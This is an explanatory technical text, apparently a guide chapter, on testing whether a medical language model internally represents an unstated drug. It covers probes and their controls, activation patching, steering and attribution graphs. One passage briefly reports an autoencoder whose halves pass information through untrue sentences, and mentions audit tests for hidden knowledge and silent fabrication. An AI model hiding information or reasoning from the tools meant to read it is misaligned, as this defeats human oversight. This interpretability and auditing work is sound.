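The logit lens will miss "cisplatin" if the model stores the drug in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't turn into that word. A probe learns that form from examples. The evaluator collects hidden states from cases that imply cisplatin and from similar cases that don't, then trains a small classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier also works on new cases, the hidden states contain information that separates the two groups, but it is hard to show that this information represents the drug.

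### Building a cisplatin probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p(cisplatin) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but suppose one had only two, 2 and −1. If the probe's weights are 1.5 and 0.5 and its constant is −1, the total is (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 1 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.82.

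If every cisplatin case had bladder cancer, the probe could simply learn to detect bladder cancer. The earlier testicular cancer cases avoid this, because only the side effect shows whether the question is about cisplatin or bleomycin:

| Drug implied | Side effect in training cases | Side effect kept for the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Cisplatin | Hearing loss | Kidney damage with low magnesium |
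| Bleomycin | Scarred lungs | Dark, whip-like streaks on the skin |

The evaluator then takes these steps:

1. Write a few hundred cases in several wordings each, and have a clinician confirm which drug each one implies.
2. Run them with the letter-only prompt, varying the order of the options, and save the hidden state after every layer at the last position before the letter.
3. Split the data by patient, so that all wordings of one case fall on the same side.
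4. Train one probe per layer, and choose the layer on a separate validation set.
5. Test the chosen probe on new patients with the familiar side effects, and then on the side effects it has never seen.
6. Apply it to the original bladder cancer question.

A few hundred labelled cases may be enough to train a probe. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained probes on models that answer questions about medical images. On pathology questions, 50 labelled examples gave more than 71% accuracy. With 1,000 examples, accuracy was about 12 points higher, but there was little gain after 500.

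New wordings are a real test, as Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. Their probes judged whether a proposed answer to a MedQA question was correct, which is a different target from an unstated drug. They trained the probes on textbook-style wording and tested four open-weight models. The average AUROC was 0.775 on new questions in the same style, and it fell when the questions changed:

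| Change from the training questions | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Patient, clinical-note or colloquial wording | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes were barely better than guessing. The AUROC stayed at 0.56 when the researchers rewrote 100 of the questions as MedQA-style vignettes, so the format was not the reason. Changes in wording and specialty together could not explain the whole drop either. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues attribute it to how MedMCQA's questions were constructed, most plausibly the wrong options. A cisplatin probe could also depend on how the evaluator constructed the training vignettes, so the test set should include some real exam questions. Training on all four styles recovered 0.06 of the loss from rewording. The probes also tended to reject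 correct statements that contained a negation, so the evaluator should include findings such as "his hearing is normal".

Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer using the same questions on which they reported the score, which probably makes 0.775 slightly too high. For the two larger models, the probe did no better than asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading the probability of "Yes", so an evaluator who only wants to detect wrong answers may not need a probe.

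### Controls for the probe

A high score means little without these comparisons:

| Control | Result that would undermine the probe |
|---|---|
| Train the same classifier on word counts | It does about as well as the probe |
| Train the probe on random labels | It still does well |
| Take the hidden states from an untrained copy of the model | The probe still works |
| Remove the side effect from the test cases | The probe still separates the two drugs |
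| Add cases of another drug that cross-links DNA | The probe labels them cisplatin |

A classifier that only counts words should do well on the familiar side effects, because the word "hearing" is enough to identify the answer. A probe score of 95% on those cases is therefore almost no evidence that the hidden states encode the drug. On the kidney and skin cases, the word-count classifier's accuracy should drop to about 50%. If the probe still scores 85% there, it has found something that connects hearing loss with kidney damage, probably the drug.

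*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* makes this comparison more fully for mathematics. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the reasoning steps a model could do without. It was at least 80% accurate when it used the model's hidden states, and less accurate when it used word patterns or another model's sentence summaries. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the model processed each step without the text before it, so the useful information depended on context as well as on the words in the step.

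**Random labels.** A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier with that many weights can fit almost any labels for up to 4,097 cases, even labels from coin tosses, so accuracy on the training cases is worthless as evidence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, then calculated:

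selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Suppose the evaluator doesn't split the data by patient, so wordings of the same case are in both the training and test sets. The probe scores 94% with real labels and 90% when each patient is given a random label. Its selectivity is only 4 points, so it could have got most of its score by recognising patients. With a proper split, nothing in the training set predicts a new patient's random label, so the random-label score should be near chance. Mishra and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.488 with shuffled labels. A clearly higher AUROC would suggest that information had leaked between the sets.

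Hewitt and Liang found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. But selectivity depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the states came from an untrained model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels reward pure memorisation and make a task quite unlike the real one.

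A more targeted control shuffles the labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used one because a probe might only detect a hidden state's position in the text. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe could exploit only position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. If the cisplatin cases covered several cancers, the evaluator could shuffle labels within each cancer to see how well a probe can predict them from the type of cancer alone.

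**An untrained copy of the model**, with random weights, still mixes the words of the question together but has no medical knowledge. A classifier can do surprisingly well with such mixtures. Hewitt and Liang found that classifiers labelled parts of speech only about as accurately from one layer of an early language model as from a random representation. The cisplatin probe should fail on the unseen side effects when it is trained on the untrained model's hidden states.

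One control removes the side effect from each case, so nothing in the text should indicate which of the two drugs the question is about. If the probe still separates the cases, they differ in some other way, perhaps because the evaluator made the cisplatin patients older without noticing. The original bladder cancer question is unsuitable for this control because the cancer alone suggests cisplatin.

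The hidden state just before the answer letter also carries information about the upcoming answer. If "cross-linking DNA" is always the right option in cisplatin cases, a probe for cisplatin may be detecting that option instead. Cases involving cyclophosphamide, another chemotherapy drug, can test for this because it also cross-links DNA but has a different typical side effect, bleeding from the bladder. If the probe labels those patients "cisplatin", it has probably learned the mechanism rather than the drug.

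### What probes recover from questions about medical images

Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained their probes to pick the correct answer option from the hidden state at the last input token. The models themselves stayed fixed. These are average accuracies over three sets of questions about pathology and radiology images:

| Model | Model's own answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 57.1% | 79.5% |
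| Gemma 27B | 69.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 66.4% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 73.4% | 84.6% |

The larger Gemma model leads the smaller one by 12 points when the models answer directly, but by only 2.5 points when probes are used. For Qwen, the lead shrinks from 7 points to 4. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that small models contain much more of the answer than their replies show, and that the main difficulty is extracting it.

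Their own control suggests a less exciting explanation for part of this. They retrained the probes for two models with a blank image in place of every real one:

| Model and question set | Probe, real image | Probe, blank image | Model's own answers, real image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, SLAKE | 82.4% | 67.2% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, VQA-RAD | 76.0% | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | 84.1% | 67.7% | 76.6% |
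| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD | 75.3% | 68.4% | 69.6% |

On VQA-RAD, a probe without the image scored about as well as the model with the image. Each probe had up to 1,000 labelled examples to learn patterns in the questions and answers from, while the models got none. Such patterns would lift small and large models to a similar level, narrowing the gap between them. Including the image raises the probes' scores by 7 to 16 points, so they also recover some visual information. The biggest gains were on the pathology questions, where Gemma 4B went from 57% to 86%, but the published blank-image results don't cover that set.

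The comparison is fairer when the model also gets training examples. Some of the probes' advantage seems real, because even then they led on SLAKE (84.7% to 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% to 59.5%), though not on the pathology questions.

For one Qwen model, probe accuracy rose from about 50% before the first layer to 80% at the last. The low start is expected if every prompt ends with the same token, because that token's hidden state can't reflect the case until the layers have brought in information from earlier tokens.

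### Where a model keeps drug groups

Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, two-option questions, such as which compound is an adrenergic alpha-agonist. They trained some probes to distinguish alpha-agonists, which activate a receptor, from alpha-antagonists, which block it, and others to distinguish nervous system stimulants from depressants. Each drug group had 300 prompts.

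Probes on single tokens of the drug group's name did little better than chance. When the researchers summed the hidden states of all the tokens in the name, accuracy was nearly perfect, even before the first layer. They conclude that the meaning of a drug group is spread over several tokens and is already present in the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token before doing any computation.

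That conclusion doesn't follow, because the group's name is in the prompt. Before the first layer, a token's numbers depend only on which token it is. The sum for "adrenergic alpha-agonists" is therefore the same in essentially every prompt, and so is the sum for "adrenergic alpha-antagonists". The probe only had to separate two fixed points, which it could also have done for two made-up words. The single-token results were poor because a token such as "adrenergic" comes before the two names diverge, and these models process text from left to right, so its hidden state can't depend on which name follows.

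Khwaja and colleagues used activation patching, which gives better evidence on location. Replacing the hidden states at the group's name changed the answer scores mainly when done in the first ten layers, and most strongly at the name's middle tokens. But changing those states so early is close to changing the word. Neither result shows how a model represents a drug the question doesn't name.

### Whether intermediate concepts appear in order

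If a model infers cisplatin and then works out its mechanism, we might expect a probe to find the drug in earlier layers than the answer. Yao, Du and colleagues found this order in models they trained from scratch (*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, 2025). They used the smallest GPT-2 design and made-up facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The questions chained up to four of these facts, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", and the model had to answer immediately.

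Linear probes found all the intermediate people in the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Replacing that state with one from a question with a different first person in the chain had the strongest effect in the first layer. For the second person, the effect was strongest in layers 2 and 3, and later people mattered in deeper layers, so the model was looking up one link after another.

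It needed a lot of practice to do so. About 20,000 questions were enough for two links, but three links took ten times as many and four links a hundred times as many. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of layers L for k links, under some assumptions about the model's attention:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per value, d is the length of a hidden state, and H is the number of attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens in parallel. For this GPT-2 at 16 bits, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula would allow four links in a single layer. The evidence for one link at a time comes from the experiments.

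Models trained on ordinary text don't always follow this order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied real-world questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B answered correctly, along with all the single facts involved. Instead of training a probe, they pasted a hidden state into a different prompt and checked whether the model then wrote the name of the linking fact or the answer. The table gives the average earliest layer at which this worked in Llama:

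| Links in the question | First linking fact, at the subject's name | First linking fact, at the last token | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 4.2 |

With four links, the final answer was readable before the first linking fact, even at the subject's name. Liu and colleagues don't report this reversed order with two links because they compare the answer with the linking fact at the subject's name. At the last token, where an evaluator would normally place the cisplatin probe, Llama's answer was readable before the linking fact even with two links.

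They suggest that the model recalls many likely facts at once in its early layers, including the answer, and that later layers select among them. Early readings can be noisy because the model's text may match an answer by accident, but the four-link result held after they filtered for such matches. The early answer also seemed to matter less in Llama, the stronger model. Disturbing early hidden states at the last few tokens had a large effect on GPT-J's answers but a much smaller one on Llama's.

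The two studies are compatible. A model trained on random invented facts can associate Jennifer with the final answer only through the links, but a model trained on millions of medical pages may associate bladder cancer chemotherapy with DNA directly and also retrieve cisplatin. MedQA is much closer to the second case.

### When the probe finds cisplatin late or not at all

Suppose that, at the token before the answer letter, option D takes the lead at layer 16 and the probe first detects cisplatin at layer 20. The model may still have used the drug to choose D, because it may have identified cisplatin at an earlier token and passed the result on in a form the probe doesn't recognise. The evaluator should also train probes at other positions, especially the end of the hearing test result, after all the main clues have appeared. If cisplatin is detectable there at layer 8, the late detection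 before the answer letter is much weaker evidence that the model chose D without identifying the drug.

A probe that never finds cisplatin is harder to interpret. Nourbakhsh and colleagues note that information can be present in a form that a linear probe can't read, or spread over several layers. The evaluator can narrow down the explanation by asking the model to name, in free text, the drug that caused the symptoms. If it can't name cisplatin, the probe's failure is unsurprising. If it can, the evaluator should run the probe just before the model writes the name. If the probe works there but fails just before the answer letter, that is reasonable evidence that the model represents the drug differently, or not at all, when it only has to choose an option.

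### Turning hidden states into sentences

A trained probe can find only a concept the evaluator thought to look for. Some newer methods instead use a language model to describe a hidden state in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, they trained a model to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it, and the oracle identified the word from that model's hidden states. An evaluator could ask such an oracle which drug a medical model's hidden states represent.

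The oracle may infer the answer itself rather than read it from the hidden state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from a hidden state and answer from that text. If it recovers "bladder cancer" and "hearing loss", it can infer cisplatin from its own medical knowledge, even if the model under test never did.

Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers for their training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns a hidden state into a short text, and a second turns the text back into a hidden state. The two learn together to make the reconstruction match the original, and the researchers score the match as:

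variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the hidden states)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average state, and 1 is perfect. Their method reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8, and they have released trained versions for some open-weight models.

The descriptions can reflect information the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to "mouse", converted the edited text back into numbers and pushed the model's hidden state in that direction. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

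But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right and the details wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king who isn't in it. For the bladder cancer question, "side effects of chemotherapy" would be a fairly safe reading, but the method may invent a detail as specific as "cisplatin". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training did not lower the rate of false claims. A claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens, so the evaluator should check for that.

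A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's statements are true. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B that began their training with implausible statements. One reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as a normal autoencoder, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Its two halves had apparently learned to pass information through the sentences whether or not they were true.

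Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the method in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used hidden states from several layers and positions and reduced the number of false claims. They also found that long training can make the method worse at some tasks auditors need, such as those in their tests for hidden knowledge, misleading hints and silent fabrication.

For medical questions, decoders that describe hidden states in words are best for suggesting what to look for. If a description mentions carboplatin, a drug related to cisplatin, the evaluator can train a probe to distinguish the two drugs. The descriptions need the same controls as a probe, particularly the matched cases with hearing loss and scarred lungs, because a decoder that writes "cisplatin" for both kinds of case is of no use here.

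### Information that the answer may not use

A hidden state can contain a fact that has no effect on the answer. The triage study by Basu and colleagues looks like a medical example. Their probe for dangerous cases had an AUROC of 0.98, but Qwen 2.5 7B itself flagged only 45% of those cases. They describe this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

The gap between the probe and the model's replies is probably much smaller than it appears. AUROC and the share of dangerous cases detected are different measures, so subtracting one from the other has no clear meaning. A better method of reading the model's replies raised the share detected from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have relied on writing style, since most of the dangerous cases came from one physician and most of the harmless ones from real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC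 of about 0.83. The probe reached 0.95 by layer 3, which suggests that fairly superficial features were enough for much of its score. A word-count control would help to settle this.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Ming Liu, 2026; he did not work on *Layer-Order Inversion*) found a weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B but also tested whether it could be used to correct the model's answers. The probe classified wrong MedQA answers by whether the model usually gets the question right. It was 71.6% accurate, against 66.7% for always guessing the larger group. Pushing the hidden states in directions based on this signal, in 29 different ways, barely changed the model's accuracy.

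Liu also compared two methods of finding such directions. The methods classified the errors about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5% on a three-way version of the task, but found clearly different directions. So even when the model uses the information, it may not use the direction that a probe learns.

Even if the cisplatin probe passes every control and detects the drug in the model's hidden states on the bladder cancer question, it can't show whether the model used cisplatin to choose D. The model could have represented cisplatin while processing the description of the chemotherapy, then chosen D because it associates bladder cancer treatment with DNA.

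## Altering hidden states to test what causes the answer

To find out whether the model used cisplatin to choose D, the evaluator has to change the model's hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching with two vignettes

Activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another, needs two vignettes that differ in one finding and have different right answers. The testicular cancer cases fit this well. Hearing loss points to cisplatin and option D (cross-linking DNA), while scarred lungs point to bleomycin and option C (generating free radicals). The evaluator runs the model three times:

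1. The clean run uses the hearing-loss version, and the evaluator saves the hidden state at every layer and token position.
2. The altered run uses the scarred-lungs version.
3. The patched run uses the scarred-lungs version again, but at one layer and position the evaluator swaps in the state saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that as usual.

*PatchLens* illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying a hidden state from the first prompt into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that state carried enough information to produce the answer there. When the prompts are two medical vignettes, they should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one matches the same place in the other.

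The usual measure is the normalised logit difference. LD is the logit of D minus the logit of C:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_clean − LD_altered)

Suppose D leads C by 4 in the clean run and trails it by 1 in the altered run. With the patch, D leads by 2.5, so the model would now choose D over C for a man with scarred lungs. The effect is (2.5 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.7, which means the patch restored 70% of the difference between the two runs.

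An effect near 1 means that the copied state was enough to restore the clean preference in this question. Some patches do this trivially. At the last layer and last position, the effect is always exactly 1 because the model computes the logits directly from that state. Copying the states of all the side-effect words before the first layer is the same as editing the words. The informative patches are between these extremes, for example in a middle layer at the end of the sentence about the hearing test.

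An effect near 0 means that changing this state alone made little or no difference. The information may be at another position, or later layers may have used the words about scarred lungs, which are still in the prompt. The effects of separate patches can add up to more than 1, so an effect of 0.7 doesn't mean that the state accounts for 70% of the answer.

The formula becomes unstable when the clean and altered runs barely differ. If the difference is 0.3 in the clean run and 0.1 in the altered run, a patch that raises the latter to 0.9 has an effect of 4. The evaluator should drop pairs like this because the model hardly distinguishes the two patients.

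### Restoring a state and removing it

The patch above restores a clean state in the altered run. The evaluator can also go the other way and put a scarred-lungs state into the hearing-loss run, which removes the original information. The two tests can disagree when the model holds the relevant information in two places:

| How the model uses the two states | Restoring one of them | Removing one of them |
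|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Brings back D | Changes nothing |
| It needs both | Changes nothing | Loses D |

A restored answer shows only that the information in the hidden state is sufficient to produce it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) treats it as evidence that the model needs that information, but only removing the information can show this.

### Finding out what the copied state represents

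A successful patch shows that something in the hidden state affects the answer, and the choice of altered question narrows down what that could be. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes patching experiments on multiple-choice questions that swap either the correct option's letter or its content. Exchanging the texts of options C and D would test how the model attaches a letter to its choice, while replacing hearing loss with scarred lungs tests the medical part of the answer.

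Even then, the copied state may carry only the hearing loss, and later layers may infer the drug or skip it. To narrow this down, the evaluator can copy just the part of the state that the cisplatin probe reads, where w is the list of the probe's weights:

h_new = h_altered + [ w · (h_clean − h_altered) / (w · w) ] w

The state remains that of the patient with scarred lungs in every other direction. If the evaluator trained the probe on side effects other than hearing loss and this patch still moves the answer towards D, the answer depends on something that different cisplatin cases share. If the patch doesn't affect the answer, the model may use a different direction from the one the probe learned, as Ming Liu's results on MedQA suggested.

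The cases' shared feature could still be the drug's mechanism rather than the drug itself. A second question about the same patient can distinguish the two, such as whether the drug is a platinum compound, like cisplatin, or an antibiotic from soil bacteria, like bleomycin. Because the model processes text from left to right, the state at the end of the vignette is the same whichever question follows. A patch that changes both answers from bleomycin's to cisplatin's is much better evidence that the shared feature is the drug than a patch that changes only the first.

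Patching needs controls too. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes a careful design with 512 science questions and three open-weight models. The researchers used separate questions to choose the layers, and they patched in both directions. They also made random changes of the same size, to show how much any disturbance moves the answer, and replaced states with themselves, which should have no effect unless the software has a fault.

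GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so patching every layer and position for a 200-token question takes 7,200 runs for each pair of vignettes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends attribution patching, a faster approximation that estimates the effects from how steeply the logit difference changes with each state. The evaluator then checks the largest estimates with real patches.

### Where five models process medical facts

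Marinescu and colleagues used patching to map medical knowledge in Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B, MedGemma-27B, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B. They combined it with three other methods:

- They projected the hidden states onto a few dimensions to see whether related diseases or drugs formed clusters.
- They measured how sensitive the answer was to each layer's weights.
- They removed one layer at a time and had GPT-4o rate how much the reply got worse.

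For Llama, which has 80 layers, the methods gave this map:

| Type of information | Layers |
|---|---|
| Patient's age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5 or 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Doses | Somewhere in 0–40 |

Most of this is in the first half of the model. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen, most of the analyses pointed to the second half, so an evaluator cannot use a map of one model to choose which layers to alter in another.

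The map is also less certain than it looks. For three of the four methods, Marinescu and colleagues selected the layers that scored in the top quarter, which would pick out some layers even if none stood out. The methods also disagreed about some layers, as the two ranges for diseases suggest.

A patch counted as successful if its effect was above 0.5. Patches succeeded more often in GPT-OSS-120B and the two Gemma models than in Llama and Qwen. The paper plots the success rate for each layer but gives no overall percentage.

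Some of the successes may come from the unstable formula. In the drug-dose test, the patient takes 5 mg of the blood pressure drug amlodipine in the clean prompt and 100 mg in the altered one. The expected answers are "stable" and "dead", respectively. The average effect at the best layer was 7.33 for Qwen and 4.23 for GPT-OSS-120B, with standard deviations of 12.29 and 11.04. Averages this far above 1 suggest that the models barely distinguished the two doses for some prompts, yet an effect of 7 would still count as a success.

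The prompts are also much simpler than MedQA vignettes. In the disease test's clean prompt, a patient has chest pain and shortness of breath, and the expected diagnosis is angina. The altered prompt replaces shortness of breath with coughing, and the expected diagnosis is pneumonia. The prompts have no answer letters, and each requires a single inference. The study shows that patching can work on medical text, but it doesn't show where a model would infer cisplatin and then its mechanism.

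### Pushing a model towards a diagnosis

Instead of copying a state from another run, an evaluator can add a fixed list of numbers to it, which researchers call steering. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, did this on a task that ends in a single letter. They gave 11 open-weight models hospital discharge summaries and asked which of 17 disease groups, such as circulatory or respiratory, the main diagnosis belonged to. For each group, they calculated a direction that separated its summaries from the others. They then added the correct group's direction to the last hidden state before the answer and measured the probability of the correct letter:

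| Model | Probability before | Change | Change beyond a random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

The last column subtracts the effect of pushing the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction. For Qwen3-8B, these random pushes accounted for about a third of the gain. For some models, the last column is higher than the total because random pushes made them worse.

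Vaidyanathan and colleagues included three other controls: directions from shuffled labels, directions for the wrong disease group, and the direction that most directly raises the correct letter's logit. The last control matters for one-letter answers because a "diagnosis" direction might only make the model favour a particular letter. The disease directions were almost unrelated to the letter directions, and shifting hidden states along the letter directions did not reproduce the effect.

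They conclude that all 11 models use these concepts causally. The evidence is fairly good for the Qwen models, but the confidence interval includes zero for two of the large Gemma models. Also, a successful push shows only that a model responds to the concept when someone adds it. Pushing in the opposite direction, which is closer to a removal test, lowered the probability of the correct letter.

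The layer where a probe scores highest is a poor guide to where an intervention will change the answer. Probes could read the disease group about equally well throughout the models, but in the Qwen models, pushing the hidden states worked best 60% to 85% of the way through. In Qwen3-8B, the effect there was more than ten times as large as at other depths where the group was just as readable.

In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, pushing Qwen 2.5 7B towards recognising danger helped only when the push was strong. They added the average difference between detected and missed emergencies to the hidden states at a late layer. This corrected 6 of the 79 missed emergencies and lost 6 of the 65 that the model had caught. In a similar test at the next layer, a push of the same strength corrected 5 and lost 5, while a random direction corrected 7. A push ten times as strong corrected 19 and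 lost 4. They call the first test activation patching, but adding an average difference is cruder than using the state from a matched patient. The results show that this method can repair a minority of the errors, but they give little evidence about whether the model's answers normally depend on these states.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

A single number in a hidden state usually responds to many unrelated things, so it has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list, z, in which nearly all the entries are zero. It learns by minimising:

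loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

Here ĥ is the hidden state that the network rebuilds from z. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second keeps most entries of z, called features, at zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, so the label is an interpretation.

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another on one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains the method. The researchers work through these steps:

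1. They train a replacement model that imitates the original. It uses features, 30 million of them for Haiku, in place of the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time.
2. On the chosen prompt, they record what the replacement gets wrong as separate error terms, and they copy the original model's attention.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the answer.
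4. They delete the weak links and group features with similar meanings.
5. They suppress or activate a group in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential, because the graph describes the replacement and is only a hypothesis about Haiku.

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". So the intermediate step affected the answer, despite the direct link.

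### The preeclampsia case

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a medical vignette. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Haiku had to name one other symptom to ask about, and it answered "visual disturbances". Its other leading candidate was protein in the urine.

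Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, and the model wrote it only after giving its answer, when justifying it. But the graph contained a group of features that respond to preeclampsia, some most strongly to the word itself. The features for pregnancy contributed most to this group, followed by those for blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two leading answers. Features for another possible diagnosis, disease of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were active at the same time.

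The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in Haiku itself. The features for other signs of preeclampsia became inactive, and Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

This is the closest published match to the cisplatin problem, because the model gives a short answer and an unnamed diagnosis links that answer to the findings. The changed answer is the strongest part of the evidence, since a model that had only been damaged by suppressing the features would probably not have switched to a sensible question about the rival diagnosis. The drop in the related features' activity is weaker evidence, because the intervention method can guarantee some of the internal effects predicted from the graph.

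Two more tests would strengthen the case. Suppressing an unrelated group of features by the same amount would show how easily the answer changes. Replacing the preeclampsia features with those of a third disease, as was done with Texas and California, would show whether the answer changes to match the diagnosis.

Another of their vignettes gave a less clear result. A 45-year-old man has had worsening fatigue and breathlessness for a month, and his ankles swell by evening. The model's answer was to ask about chest pain. Features for heart failure received clear input from the swelling and breathlessness. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also supported the answer, but they received only weak input from the listed symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good way to distinguish the two conditions. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the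 model was comparing them in this way or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced its answer.

The researchers acknowledge that these examples are selective. The preeclampsia vignette has textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis. Their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small part of what the model did. They also warn that the case does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. The case shows that a model can use an unstated diagnosis to reach a short answer, but not how often this happens.

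### Flawed MedQA questions and "reasoning" features

An intervention is easiest to interpret when the question has one clear right answer, and some MedQA questions don't. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, traced the 63 test questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong back to their original question banks. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them, and 12 had ambiguities that the question banks have since corrected. In one of the ambiguous questions, a baby has a heart murmur that could come from the mother's drinking or from a missing piece of chromosome 22, which is the answer in the key. The corrected version adds muscle spasms during the blood pressure reading, which point to the missing piece of chromosome 22.

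That left 37 genuine errors. The 26 flawed questions make up 2% of the test set, and there are probably more, because Liu and colleagues did not check the questions that o1 got right. With scores now near 97%, even 26 could account for a large part of the remaining errors. Models rarely flag the flaws. GPT-5.2 Pro flagged six of the 26, and o1 and o3-mini flagged none. An evaluator should remove these questions before patching, or use them to check whether a model is recalling answers, since a model that gets one right without the figure may have seen the answer before.

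Liu and colleagues sorted the 37 errors by reading o1's written reasoning, and then did the same for three other models' errors on those questions:

| Type of error | o1 | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing the findings wrongly | 11 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Choosing or understanding treatment | 11 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 9 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Ethics or statistics | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
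| Total | 37 | 22 | 19 | 23 |

The researchers chose questions o1 had failed, so the totals do not mean that it is the weakest model. The categories describe written reasoning, so an evaluator cannot apply them to an answer that is only "D".

In the last part of the study, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They looked for features that are most active around words typical of reasoning, and then strengthened these features as the model answered:

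| Strength | MedQA accuracy | MedQA reasoning tokens | PubMedQA accuracy | MedMCQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 1,682 | 70.8% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 1,886 | 73.9% | 52.2% |
| 4 | 58.9% | 2,912 | 73.7% | 52.5% |

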